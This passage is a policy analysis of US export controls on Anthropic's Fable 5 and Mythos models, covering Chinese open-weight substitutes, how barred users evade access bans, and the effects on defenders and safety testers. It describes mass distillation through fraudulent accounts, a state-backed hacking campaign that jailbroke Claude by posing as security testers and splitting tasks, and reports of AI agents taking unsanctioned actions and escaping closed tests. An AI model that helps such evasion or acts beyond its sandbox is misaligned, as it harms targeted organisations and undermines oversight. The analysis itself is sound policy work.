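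These examples suggest that many governments wanting to depend less on the United States would adapt an open-weight model, since few can afford to train a leading model from scratch. The best open-weight models are Chinese. A government could run one on its own computers, where neither the US nor the Chinese government could switch it off, but it would still depend on a Chinese company for the next version.

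### Would China's draft controls reduce the supply?

The supply of substitutes depends on Chinese companies continuing to publish their best weights, and the Chinese government may limit this. Announcement No. 48, a draft from October 2026, would restrict exports of frontier model weights above certain thresholds, including one of 2 trillion parameters.

The House committee mentions reports that Beijing was considering limits on foreign access to China's most advanced models. This would be a change of direction. According to the committee, China's State Council had called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and state funds and subsidised computing helped developers offer their models cheaply. Beijing may be worried, as Washington is, that advanced models could be used to break into its own country's networks.

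GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro are already public, so they will stay available whatever Beijing decides about the draft. Anyone cut off from Mythos 5 would still have a substitute of roughly the same strength for some tasks. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights the month after the draft appeared. Developers who expect a restriction may hurry to publish before it takes effect.

A size threshold would also miss some of the most dangerous models. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier* (scaling01, 2026) puts Kimi K3 at 2.8 trillion parameters, and Tunguz (2026) lists Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 at 2.4 trillion, so both exceed the threshold. GLM-5.3 has only about 700 billion, yet in September CAISI ranked it above every other open-weight model at hacking. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that Z.ai kept the same base model as GLM-5.2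 and attributed all of the improvement to further training. A company could therefore make a model much better at hacking without making it larger.

If China adopted and enforced the draft, it would affect the next generation of very large models. This could matter a great deal to an American export control, because the strongest substitutes would no longer be free to download. But foreigners might still use the models through hosted services, and China's rules would not apply to open-weight developers in other countries.

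Chinese developers have also begun to show a little restraint. Z.ai delayed publishing GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, because the model is skilled at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The delay seems to have achieved little, since Fasano and colleagues easily got past those safeguards.

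### Does the United States restrict Chinese models at home?

American measures so far have done little to stop people in the United States from using Chinese models. Z.ai is on the Commerce Department's Entity List under its older name, Zhipu, but Americans can still download its models. In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory, which the House committees drew on, but it is not binding. The White House's voluntary scheme for reviewing models with strong hacking abilities leaves out open models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

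The House committees recommended further measures in November, including building a competitive American open-weight model, finding out which models companies are running, and penalising developers who copy American models without permission. They compare Chinese AI to equipment from Huawei and ZTE. American phone networks bought that equipment because it was cheap, and Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to replace it. The committees argue that a model would be harder to remove because it can end up inside other products under a different name.

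Some in Washington want to go further and stop American developers from publishing the weights of their most advanced models. Just Security's article argues that this would push the rest of the world towards Chinese models without slowing China down. The argument is strong for hacking, at least, because CAISI's top-ranked open-weight models in June and September were both Chinese. An American restriction would have removed only weaker ones.

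Restricting Chinese models in the United States might protect American companies from hidden flaws or dependence on a foreign supplier. It would do almost nothing to stop attackers in other countries, who could keep downloading the same weights. It would also leave law-abiding Americans with fewer alternatives the next time the US government takes an American model offline.

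## Can a provider keep barred users out?

A provider can keep most barred users out of a model by offering it only to organisations it has checked, but it can't reliably keep them out if anyone can sign up. Someone who loses access to Fable 5 can switch to another model or come back under a false name.

### What the provider knows about a request

A provider learns very little about a person who signs up directly. According to the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, the provider gets an email address, an IP address (the number that identifies an internet connection) and a registration form that doesn't ask about nationality. Paying customers also supply a card, which usually shows the country of the bank that issued it.

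An IP address gives a rough location, because internet companies use particular blocks of addresses in particular places. But a virtual private network (VPN) sends a user's traffic through a server elsewhere, so someone in Moscow can appear to be in Amsterdam. Providers can recognise many VPN servers, but a residential proxy is harder to spot because it uses an ordinary home's internet connection.

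The provider often knows even less when a request comes through another company. Anthropic also sells access through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Aggregators such as OpenRouter can automatically hide information about the user, according to the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency in a September 2026 advisory on distillation.

Suppose a software company in Ohio sells a coding assistant that calls Fable 5 in the background, and a programmer at a Canadian bank uses it. Anthropic sees a request from the Ohio company's account and may never learn that it came from the bank. In June, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies to trace such uses themselves by finding out which staff and offices could access the models and whether any software would switch to them automatically.

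Automated agents make it even harder to keep barred users out. If a program sends code to Fable 5 every night and emails the results to a team spread across five countries, nobody is at the keyboard for the provider to check when the request arrives.

### Why a ban by nationality became a shutdown for everyone

None of this information reveals nationality. A French engineer and her American colleague in the same Chicago office share a network and perhaps a company account. The June letter barred only the French engineer, but Anthropic could not tell the two apart, so it switched the models off for both.

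Anthropic checks some users' identities by asking for a physical passport, driving licence or national identity card, and sometimes a live selfie, according to its *Identity verification on Claude*. But these documents would not have shown who was barred. A driving licence usually doesn't state citizenship. A passport does, but the ordinary deemed export rules exempt US permanent residents, so a British passport could belong to a visitor whose access requires an export licence or a green-card holder whose access doesn't. Business customers give their legal name, address and registration number, which don't show who works for them.

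Barred users are hard to identify among the enormous number of users whom nobody at Anthropic has met. R Street's example of the problem, "a foreign-born engineer sitting in your San Francisco office", is a poor one because employers already see their staff's identity documents.

### Could AI companies check customers as banks do?

American banks have to verify their customers' identities under "know your customer" rules. R Street objects that these rules come from the Bank Secrecy Act and don't legally apply to AI companies. Congress could change the law, but cost and accuracy are more lasting problems.

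An honest person can fail Anthropic's check because of a blurry photo, an expired document or a technical fault. Suppose a provider checks 100 million users at $1 each, wrongly rejecting 2% of honest users and catching 95% of barred ones. It would spend $100 million and turn away about 2 million honest people. If 10,000 barred users tried to get in, 500 would succeed.

I made up the figure of 500 accounts, but that many would be plenty for a foreign laboratory. China's Z.ai used 273 accounts in one ten-day campaign against Claude, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026).

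Banks make the same kinds of error, but they have two advantages. A criminal who uses a bank has to leave money in the account, at least briefly, and the bank can freeze it, whereas a banned AI user loses only a subscription, perhaps one bought with a stolen card. Banks also accept foreign customers and screen mainly for particular sanctioned people, companies and countries, which is easier than excluding every foreigner.

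Even so, banks struggle to stop money mules, people who open genuine accounts and move money for someone else. AI providers have a similar problem because an authorised user can pass answers on. R Street notes that nothing in the June directive stopped an American from asking Fable 5 a question and forwarding the answer to a foreigner.

No check at sign-up can stop an approved user from sharing access or output with barred users. A provider might notice an account that is as active as fifty people, but it could miss one that passes on a working exploit, which can be a single short file.

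### Chinese laboratories and their false accounts

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere. Anthropic's reports on distillation are the best evidence of how well such a ban works. In February, Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of using fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). In September, it reported much larger campaigns.

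| Laboratory | Period | Exchanges with Claude | Accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax | reported February 2026 | over 16 million | about 24,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | over 1,500 |
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | over 3,500 at the peak |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | 5,380 in one network |
| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 273 in one campaign |
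| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | not reported |

The laboratories mostly got access through resellers known as "transfer stations", which open thousands of accounts with false identities and stolen cards. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the laboratories' requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved to a second pool. According to Anthropic, MiniMax set up its own reseller through a shell company.

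Some barred users reached Claude without knowing it. Anthropic says that Moonshot secretly forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude in ten days and presented the answers as coming from its own model, Kimi. One of Moonshot's customers, probably affiliated with the Chinese military, uploaded surveillance data about a person and asked for an analysis. Lutnick's letter was meant to prevent use by foreign military intelligence, but this likely military user still got access to an American model.

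Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and supports export controls, so it stands to gain from the accusations. But the three US agencies made similar accusations against six Chinese companies, though they may have relied partly on the same evidence.

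The agencies also say that Moonshot used "significant" Fable 5 data to train Kimi K3. American and British testers were already evaluating Kimi K3 in July. If the agencies are right, Moonshot must have collected the data either in the three days before the shutdown or soon after Fable 5 came back.

The table includes only the exchanges that Anthropic detected, and part of the increase since February may be due to better detection. Companies barred from using Claude were clearly still able to use it on an enormous scale.

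This scale also makes distillation easier to detect. At the peak, each of Alibaba's accounts averaged roughly 850 exchanges a day, or one every 100 seconds around the clock. Anthropic explains that a typical distillation prompt looks harmless by itself but suspicious when hundreds of coordinated accounts send tens of thousands of variations of it. It linked accounts through shared payment methods, timing and IP addresses, and traced some to individual researchers.

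Filtering requests by content may have worked better than excluding users. Anthropic says that Z.ai's staff got past its ban on Chinese users and tried to copy the hacking skills of its Fable model, but classifiers limited what they could get, so they gave up and switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's model.

### Spies and stolen accounts

A hacker needs far fewer answers than a laboratory training a model, so he is harder to notice. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group that used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, against about 30 companies and government agencies and broke into a few of them. Anthropic has "high confidence" that the Chinese state sponsored the group.

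The hackers told Claude they worked for a security firm and were testing defenses. They also divided the attack into small tasks that each looked legitimate on their own. Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, including finding flaws, writing exploits and sorting stolen data. The hackers mainly chose targets and approved important steps.

According to the Anthropic report, the company noticed the group's sustained activity in mid-September 2025 and spent ten days investigating, banning accounts as it identified them. By then the group had broken into some of its targets.

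Cody argues that no export restriction could have prevented the attack, because nothing in the prompts distinguished malicious use from a defensive test. He is probably right that another rule about who may use Claude would have added little, since Anthropic already barred users in China. But he overstates how hard detection is, because Anthropic did recognise the attack from a long series of prompts, even if a single prompt may reveal nothing.

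Users can also return after a ban. In May 2026 Anthropic banned the accounts behind a platform that gave biologists in unsupported countries covert access to Claude. One of its users had asked for help with a grant application for research on making the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. The operator returned within days, and within weeks was using ordinary subscriptions under new identities.

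The platform's customers also kept reaching Claude through business partners with "zero data retention", which leaves Anthropic no stored conversations to review. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 users' data for 30 days, which should make this kind of evasion harder on that model.

In a separate case, criminals stole a company's API key, a password that lets software use the model, and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Checking the customer's identity would not have stopped them, because the key's real owner could have passed any check.

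### What works at a smaller scale

Checking customers is much easier when a model has few of them. Project Glasswing gives at most a couple of hundred organisations access to Mythos. Anthropic can find out what each one does and who owns it, and each one knows its own staff.

The Commerce Department's permission of 26 June relied on the same advantage. Because it also covered the listed organisations' foreign employees, neither Anthropic nor the employers had to sort users by nationality. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme also covers individuals. It verifies security professionals' identities before giving them more freedom to use its models for defensive work.

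The results so far are encouraging. In September, Anthropic reported no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, and no malicious hacking with either. This is partly because the attackers had easier options. Z.ai, for example, could use Opus 4.6 instead.

However, in April The Next Web reported, citing Bloomberg, that a small online group had gained unauthorized access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it, apparently by guessing its web address. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group also used information from an earlier leak, according to Fortune (2026).

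Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's systems and had no evidence so far of any effect on Anthropic itself. The group gave Bloomberg a live demonstration, which is strong evidence that the access was real. The group reportedly did not use Mythos for attacks, and still had access when Bloomberg published its story about two weeks later. If hobbyists could do this, a foreign intelligence service probably could too.

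A provider that vets its customers can also approve the wrong one. Anthropic had knowingly given the South Korean telecommunications company access to Mythos, and no identity document would have revealed the ties to China that officials suspected.

For its public models, Anthropic can require an identity check when it sees signs of trouble, such as resale or connections from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that don't complete the check. This costs much less than checking everybody and bothers fewer honest users, but it works only on accounts that already look suspicious.

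### Does a control need a physical chokepoint?

R Street argues that export controls "can only function where physical chokepoints exist". Officials can track a weapon by its serial number and inspect the building where the buyer stores it, but they have nothing to inspect when a model is hosted.

A hosted model has a chokepoint, because every request has to pass through servers that the provider controls or rents. In some ways this is better than a border post, because the provider can block a user at any request, while a customs officer gets only one chance to stop a shipment.

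Controlling its servers lets a provider refuse a request but not identify who sent it, which a rule about foreigners requires. R Street's objection therefore holds for the June order but not for controls on hosted models in general, because a provider can enforce a rule against conduct it can observe, such as sending thousands of coordinated prompts, without knowing users' nationalities.

Reddie suggests that such safeguards should have the more modest aim of making misuse more expensive. By that standard Anthropic has had some success, since the laboratories had to obtain thousands of accounts and keep replacing them. But a company with Alibaba's resources, or a government, can afford that.

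Reddie also warns that these arrangements turn companies into gatekeepers whose commercial interests may differ from the public's. Anthropic has more reason to exclude a rival that is copying its model than to look closely at a well-behaved customer who pays on time but whose nationality is barred.

### Rules by nationality, country and named party

A rule that bars users by nationality is the hardest to enforce on a public service. The provider would have to demand documents from everyone, including its American customers, and would still misclassify some of them. Foreign agents with false papers or an American helper would get through, and most of the people kept out would be harmless. Such a rule is more practical inside a company, which already knows its employees.

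A rule by country is much easier to enforce, because a provider can check IP addresses and payment details automatically. It stops people who won't bother with a proxy and companies that want to obey the law, but it won't keep out a well-funded laboratory or intelligence service for long. If officials mainly feared Chinese and Russian military intelligence, they could have limited the rule to those countries and spared most of Fable 5's users. However, Anthropic already barred people in both countries.

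A list of banned parties is the weaker of the two forms of rule about named parties. Z.ai was already on the Commerce Department's Entity List and, according to Anthropic, used accounts in other names. A ban becomes useful once the provider has worked out who is behind an account, because the provider can then close all the accounts it links to that organisation. The ban may also deter legitimate companies from helping the organisation.

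A list of approved parties is the most reliable method, because unknown applicants get no access until someone has checked them. It also shuts out most legitimate users, so it suits Mythos 5 far better than Fable 5, which Anthropic built for the general public. Even with a list, the provider has to secure its suppliers as carefully as it vets its customers, because the group that got into Mythos Preview in April had never applied for access.

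## What do access controls do to defenders and safety researchers?

A broad access control mostly shuts out people who mean no harm, including some who are trying to make software or AI models safer. The June control interrupted their work, but the documented damage was modest because the control lasted only 18 days and did not cover older models. European government testers had the most lasting trouble getting access, though some of that trouble came from later White House requests rather than export law.

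### Software defenders

Defenders had good results with Mythos before the shutdown. According to Scientific American's *The U.S. restricted Anthropic's powerful Fable model*, Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find 271 flaws, which it then fixed in Firefox 150. Mozilla had earlier found 22 security-sensitive bugs in Firefox 148 with help from Claude Opus 4.6. It may have searched harder the second time, so we can't tell from these numbers how much better Mythos is. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, tested Mythos on its own live code and found that the model could combine several minor bugs and write code to check whether an attacker could exploit them.

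These companies used Mythos Preview, which the June letter did not cover. Cisco and the industrial security firm Dragos kept access to it throughout, according to The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order*. The only model they could lose was Mythos 5, which was three days old and, according to Anthropic, modestly better at hacking than Preview.

The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lost more. Anthropic had invited it to join Project Glasswing shortly before the order, then told the agency it would not get access. ENISA began testing Mythos 5 in September. By then, Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 to other partners.

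Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, organised the main protest, the *Open Letter on Transparent AI Cyber Protections* (2026). The signatories asked Lutnick and Cairncross to lift the control. Not all of them thought AI needs regulation, but they agreed that any rules should rest on scientific evaluations, come from a democratic process and give companies time to fix problems.

They wrote that other models could do what had alarmed officials, but also that the control had "taken the best models away from defenders". These claims are in tension, because if GPT-5.5 and Kimi are good enough to help attackers find simple flaws, they are also good enough to help defenders fix them.

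The two claims are compatible if defenders have a harder time switching models than attackers do. Edgard Capdevielle, who runs the security company Nozomi Networks, told SC Media that "while defenders are bound by policy, attackers are not". A bank's security team may need months of approvals before it can send code to a new supplier, and its lawyers may rule out a Chinese one. A criminal can use any model, or buy access to the restricted one from a reseller. This argument seems right for long controls, but few banks could have built their defenses around Fable 5 in three days.

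Fable 5 was also a limited tool for this work. Stamos told Axios (*Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model*, 2026) that nobody could give it the whole Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and ask it to find all the security bugs. He said only the Mythos models could turn a demonstration of a flaw into a fully autonomous attack.

Peter Swire, a cybersecurity professor who advised the Clinton and Obama administrations, told Scientific American that weakening a European bank's security also endangers the United States, because American banks depend on the defenses of their foreign counterparts. No one has linked a break-in to the 18 days without Fable 5, and doing so would be hard.

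Delays matter more if defenders have little time. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reported that in August more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks. Several of these companies sell the models that defenders would buy. The same month, The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* cited a CNBC report that new partners in Glasswing and OpenAI's similar Daybreak programme needed government approval. The White House said participation was voluntary, but CNBC's sources disputed this. If the sources are right, a hospital that wants the strongest tools now has to wait for both the developer and government officials.

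### What the new classifier costs

Fable 5's new classifier blocks Amazon's technique over 99% of the time. In the remaining cases, according to Anthropic, the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. The classifier also raises more false alarms "during routine coding and debugging tasks", but the company gave no figure for them. Users had already complained at the first launch that Fable 5 was too restrictive, according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* in The Decoder.

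Moussouris had predicted this in June, when she argued on Luta Security's website that defenders repeatedly find a bug, fix it and test the fix, and that removing a model's ability to help with this would harm them. Anthropic kept the ability but added a filter, so the harm depends on how often the filter blocks defensive work by mistake.

Anthropic later published a list of what the filters are meant to do:

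- **Block:** malware, ransomware and other uses that help attackers far more than defenders.
- **Block for now:** penetration testing, exploit development, bug bounty work and the search for flaws that other widely available models can't find. Anthropic wants better ways to identify legitimate professionals before it allows these.
- **Allow in principle, but often block:** finding flaws that other models or tools can already find.
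- **Allow:** secure coding, repairing simple or known flaws, analysing malware and responding to incidents.

In theory, this leaves most of Moussouris's loop intact. But Amazon's researchers also started by asking for a fix, and their scripts for testing the fixes could also demonstrate the flaws. A classifier will often be unable to distinguish a maintainer who asks for a fix and then a test from these researchers.

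Anthropic replies that accepting false alarms improves safety, because a filter that blocks every doubtful request will miss fewer dangerous ones. Suppose a model receives a million harmless requests and 100 malicious ones. A moderate filter blocks 1% of the harmless requests and misses 10% of the malicious ones. A stricter filter blocks 3% and misses 1%. The stricter filter stops nine more malicious requests but also blocks 20,000 more harmless ones.

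Whether that is a good trade depends on what the nine attackers would have gained. Blocked requests go to Claude Opus 4.8, so attackers and honest users both lose only the difference between Fable 5 and Opus 4.8. If Opus 4.8 can also find the flaws in Amazon's report, as Anthropic says, blocking this technique added almost no security, though it did help to end the export control. The trade looks much better for long, multi-step attacks, where Opus 4.8 is considerably weaker than Fable 5.

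After Fable 5's return, Moussouris wrote on Luta Security's website that most organisations would never qualify for Mythos and would have to live with these filters. She also expected every American developer to adopt oversensitive safeguards to avoid being placed under a similar control. That is plausible, but she gave no measurements of how much slower defenders had become.

### Foreign staff at AI companies

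The June letter barred Anthropic's own foreign employees from the two models. Nobody has published a reliable count of these employees. Arel's *Concerning macrostrategic implications of Fable 5 export controls* (2026), a post of self-described "low-confidence shower thoughts", mentions unsourced estimates that they make up 30% to 70% of the company's staff. The range may be so wide partly because some people count every immigrant, while the ordinary deemed export rules exempt green-card holders.

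Rozenshtein warned that such a rule could bar some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government. To repair a safeguard, an engineer first reproduces the jailbreak on the model, then trains a classifier on examples of the prompts and answers, and then attacks the repaired version to check that the repair works. The first and last steps require access to the model. If giving a British engineer that access counts as an export to Britain, she needs a licence before she can start, and BIS would probably have refused it. The company can give the job to an American, but the person who knows the classifier best may not be American.

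The rule did not prevent the repair. Anthropic trained and tested the new classifier in under three weeks, even though its foreign staff had no exemption for the first 14 days. They may have helped in ways that didn't involve using the model. The work might have gone faster if they had been able to use it, but Anthropic has not said so.

Rozenshtein's larger worry was that a lasting rule would make it very difficult for American AI companies to keep the foreign researchers they depend on. The control lasted 18 days, which is too short to test that prediction.

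Companies that buy AI models have foreign staff too. Legion, the legal technology firm that sued the government, had developers in Canada who lost access, according to SC Media UK. Those developers would have lost access even if Anthropic had been able to check everyone's nationality.

### Outside testers

The control cut off testers who were finding serious problems with Fable 5. On 9 June, launch day, Xander Davies described results from the red team he leads at Britain's AISI. (A red team attacks a system to find its weaknesses.) Within hours of getting access, the team had a jailbreak that drew malicious answers to single questions. After two more days, the team could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of a malicious task. The Stack quotes Davies as calling this "substantial progress towards a universal jailbreak".

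That sounds worse than Amazon's finding. It is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's 30 June statement that every jailbreak reported so far was minor, unless Anthropic had fixed AISI's jailbreak before the launch or was counting only later reports.

AISI does not appear to have said publicly what happened to its access after 12 June, but it almost certainly lost access because Anthropic switched the models off for everyone. Davies is American, but his citizenship might not have helped a team in Britain, because Lutnick's letter also covered sending the models out of the US. Theo Bearman, a researcher at the think tank IAPS, pointed out that while the ban lasted, AISI could not help Anthropic fix the weaknesses that worried the US government.

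The British government asked for an exemption over the first weekend, but a source close to Trump told the Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one (Stan, 2026, *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption*).

Private testers had to stop as well. 0DIN, which pays researchers for jailbreaks, tries every jailbreak in its catalogue on each new model. *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) reports that 11 worked on Fable 5 before the shutdown ended the test, compared with 91 on Opus 4.8 and 130 on Opus 4.7. Fable 5 was probably harder to break, but the unfinished test can't show by how much. The interruption affected American and foreign testers alike because Anthropic could not separate them.

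AISI resumed its work with American models over the summer. In August it disclosed that AI agents had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a routine hacking test. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* links that disclosure to Mythos 5, so AISI evidently had access to the model by then. AISI also tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

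New trouble began in September, without any export control:

- Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first giving it to AISI, although it had given it to comparable American organisations. The Financial Times called this a first for a major model, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. The company gave no public reason.
- Later that month, the White House asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep their newest models from AISI until American officials had tested them, according to Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI*.
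- By 11 October the administration had withdrawn that request, according to a Telegraph story carried in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Britain's AI minister said AISI would keep its early access.

An American official said that testing in the United States first had been the policy "with every new frontier model". That is hard to reconcile with AISI's early test of GPT-6 Astra weeks before. The June control may have made these later restrictions easier to imagine, but no public evidence shows that it caused them.

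Early access matters because a developer can still change its safeguards before launch. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that Anthropic said in 2025 it had given government testers models at several stages of development, along with early safeguards and internal security information, and had changed its defenses in response. American testers can do some of this work. But Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, thinks Britain's AISI has more overall capacity than its American counterpart, CAISI, so leaving AISI out removes testing capacity as well as a second opinion.

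### Will people still report jailbreaks?

Amazon told Anthropic about a flaw in one of its models, and Amazon's chief executive mentioned it to officials. A day later, the model was offline worldwide. Amazon resells access to Claude, so it lost a product too. Another company in its position might not report a flaw, or might tell only the developer.

Researchers who report a flaw only to the developer may no longer be able to keep it from the government, because Anthropic has promised to inform officials of significant jailbreaks. A researcher who wants a flaw fixed has to consider that reporting it could lead to a shutdown. A competitor might report a flaw in the hope of causing a shutdown. The open letter's signatories worried about the effect on research, and wrote that the purpose of this research is "continuous improvement, not to ban the technology".

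Reporting has not visibly dropped so far. Anthropic opened a programme on HackerOne, a website for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit jailbreaks that might help with hacking, and set up a team to watch for reports around the clock. 0DIN said it would resume testing when Fable 5 returned. FAR.AI published its comparison of models' resistance to jailbreaks, and AISI disclosed its August incident. In September, Anthropic published its own review of four cases in which Claude models had reached the open internet during tests that were meant to be closed.

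This is weak evidence of how willing people are to come forward, because reports that people decide not to make go unrecorded. Most of these testers also publish results for a living. A large customer that finds a flaw by accident is a more worrying case, because it has a business relationship to protect. Figures on how many reports the HackerOne programme receives, and from whom, would help, but none appear to be public.

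An agreed severity scale would make reporting less risky for researchers, because they could predict the response to a minor finding. Anthropic's draft scale runs from 0 to 4 and measures a jailbreak's capability gain, its breadth, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others could discover it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to an attacker's existing tools scores 0 overall, however easy it is to use.

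Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw disclosed in December 2021. A jailbreak would have scored high if it had got a model to find Log4Shell before anyone else could. The same jailbreak would score 0 today because every scanner detects the flaw.

If Anthropic's tests are accurate, Amazon's finding would probably also score 0, since every model tested could reproduce the exploit. The scale therefore reflects Anthropic's position in the June argument. The US government has not publicly agreed to follow the scale, and until it does, researchers can't use a low score to predict what officials will do.

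### Two views within AI safety

People who worry about the dangers of advanced AI disagreed about the control. Arel argued that it made the world less safe. Arel thinks the best hope is for a careful developer to get ahead of its rivals, then use its lead to slow down and do safety work. Arel considers Anthropic the most safety-minded of the leading developers, and thinks the control shortened its lead, which might be only months long.

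Foreign employees probably lost little research time. Arel cites an estimate by Greenblatt, an AI researcher, that Mythos made Anthropic's research 1.55 times as fast. If a foreign employee lost that entire advantage for the 14 days before the exemption, work that should have taken nine days took 14, a delay of five. The actual delay was probably shorter, because staff could still use Opus 4.8. Anthropic employees informally estimated a speedup of around four times, which would make the delay about ten days.

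Some rivals were also affected. After the White House's request to OpenAI, the public got access to GPT-5.6 eight days after it regained access to Fable 5. But OpenAI's foreign employees are not known to have faced any restriction, and the American measures did not apply to Chinese developers.

Arel makes a stronger point about incentives. Anthropic had warned the government about Mythos's hacking capabilities and put unusually strict limits on Fable 5, and officials then used its warnings against it. Other developers might conclude it is safer to say less about what their models can do. But a company that calls a model too dangerous to release and then sells a version with safeguards should expect questions about those safeguards.

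The opposing view is that safety advocates got what they had asked for, a government that could stop a deployment. In an essay published days before the letter, Amodei wrote that the government "should have the power to block or deter deployment" of a model that posed unacceptable risks. Gyges (2026) concluded in *Did Anthropic Ask For This?* that Anthropic had directly asked for what happened.

However, Amodei had attached conditions. He wanted a third-party assessment, a limit to four specific kinds of risk, and protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". Amazon's report was a third-party finding of a sort, but officials published no assessment and no standard that Anthropic had failed to meet. Amodei did ask for the power, as Gyges says, but Rozenshtein is also right that he presumably did not want officials to use it this way.

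The control was also poorly suited to what many safety advocates fear most, a dangerous model inside the company that built it. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) points out that blocking a model just before its release does not slow development. Lutnick's letter did not bar Anthropic from training a more powerful model, or its American staff from using the models it already had.

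A safety advocate can consistently support the government's new power and oppose how it was used in June. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, saw the shortage of independent testing as the main problem. He argued after the Mythos 5.1 release that an institute "has no teeth" if it relies on developers to volunteer their models, and that governments should make testing mandatory. Amodei's proposal also depends on independent testing, because a government can't act on an outside assessment if the best assessors can't access the model. The government's use of its power in June shut out AISI, whose team had just reported more progress towards a universal jailbreak than Amazon had.

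## When is a control on one model still worth imposing?

A control on one model is worth imposing when attackers who lose the model have nothing nearly as good to switch to, and most defenders can keep using it. The June control met neither condition as a response to Amazon's report, because other models could find the same simple flaws and everyone lost Fable 5. It was easier to defend as a precaution against a universal jailbreak, which nobody had yet found. Substitutes also matter less when officials impose a control to gain time or pressure a company.

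### Two theories of control

Hoefer describes two ways a government could decide which models to control. Under the incremental-risk approach, officials control a model only if it materially expands what an adversary can already do with other tools. Under the capability-based approach, they control any model with a sensitive capability, regardless of what else is available.

The main argument for the incremental-risk approach is that a control on something available everywhere burdens American companies and their allied customers, while a determined adversary just uses another model. Hoefer expects this approach to keep controls rare. Anthropic relied on this reasoning in June when it argued that other models could find the same flaws as Fable 5.

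The argument for the capability-based approach is that nobody can take a capability back once it has spread. Showing that a model offers something new takes time, and the damage may be permanent before officials have proof. Hoefer thinks critics underrate this argument.

The capability-based approach is also easier to administer, because officials need to test only one model. To judge incremental risk, they need up-to-date knowledge of rival models around the world, and Hoefer questions whether the agencies have the technical capacity. CAISI's comparisons of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 with American models suggest that the government can do this for models already on the market, but they do not show that it can do so in an afternoon, before sending a letter.

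The irreversibility argument is strongest for published model weights. It is weaker for a hosted model like Fable 5, because Anthropic could withdraw everything except the answers the model had already given, such as a working exploit or a large collection of answers that a rival could use for training. The argument still has some force, because these answers accumulate the longer a model stays on sale.

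A bigger problem is that the capability-based approach has no obvious limit on which models it covers. Hoefer notes that nearly every leading model can do something officials could call sensitive. Applied consistently in June, the approach would have covered GPT-5.5 and probably Claude Opus 4.8. Officials imposed controls on neither model. One official defended that choice with an incremental-risk argument, saying that no other model exceeded Mythos's abilities. But officials made the decision privately, so outsiders can't tell which approach they used.

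### How much does a control take from attackers?

Under the incremental-risk approach, a rough estimate of the fall in attackers' average success rate is

share of attackers kept out × (success rate with the restricted model − success rate with the best substitute)

The second part is the capability gain. The table uses made-up numbers to compare a close substitute with a weak one.

| | Close substitute | Weak substitute |
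|---|---|---|
| Success with the restricted model | 30% | 30% |
| Success with the best substitute | 28% | 10% |
| Attackers kept out | 60% | 60% |
| Fall in average success | 1.2 points | 12 points |

The other 40% of attackers get around the control and still succeed 30% of the time. The average success rate therefore falls from 30% to 28.8% with the close substitute and to 18% with the weak one.

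Better enforcement can't make a control worthwhile if the model has a close substitute. Even if the control kept out every attacker, average success would fall by only 2 points. If the substitute were weak, a control that stopped just 20% of attackers would reduce average success by twice as much.

The value of a control also depends on how long a substitute takes to catch up. Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts a month and the substitute improves by 4 points a month while the restricted model stays the same. The weak substitute catches up after five months, about as long as open-weight models took to match parts of Mythos's hacking ability. Over that time, the number of successful attacks the control prevents falls from 120 a month to zero, for a total of about 300. The close substitute catches up in two weeks, so the control prevents about three successful attacks in total.

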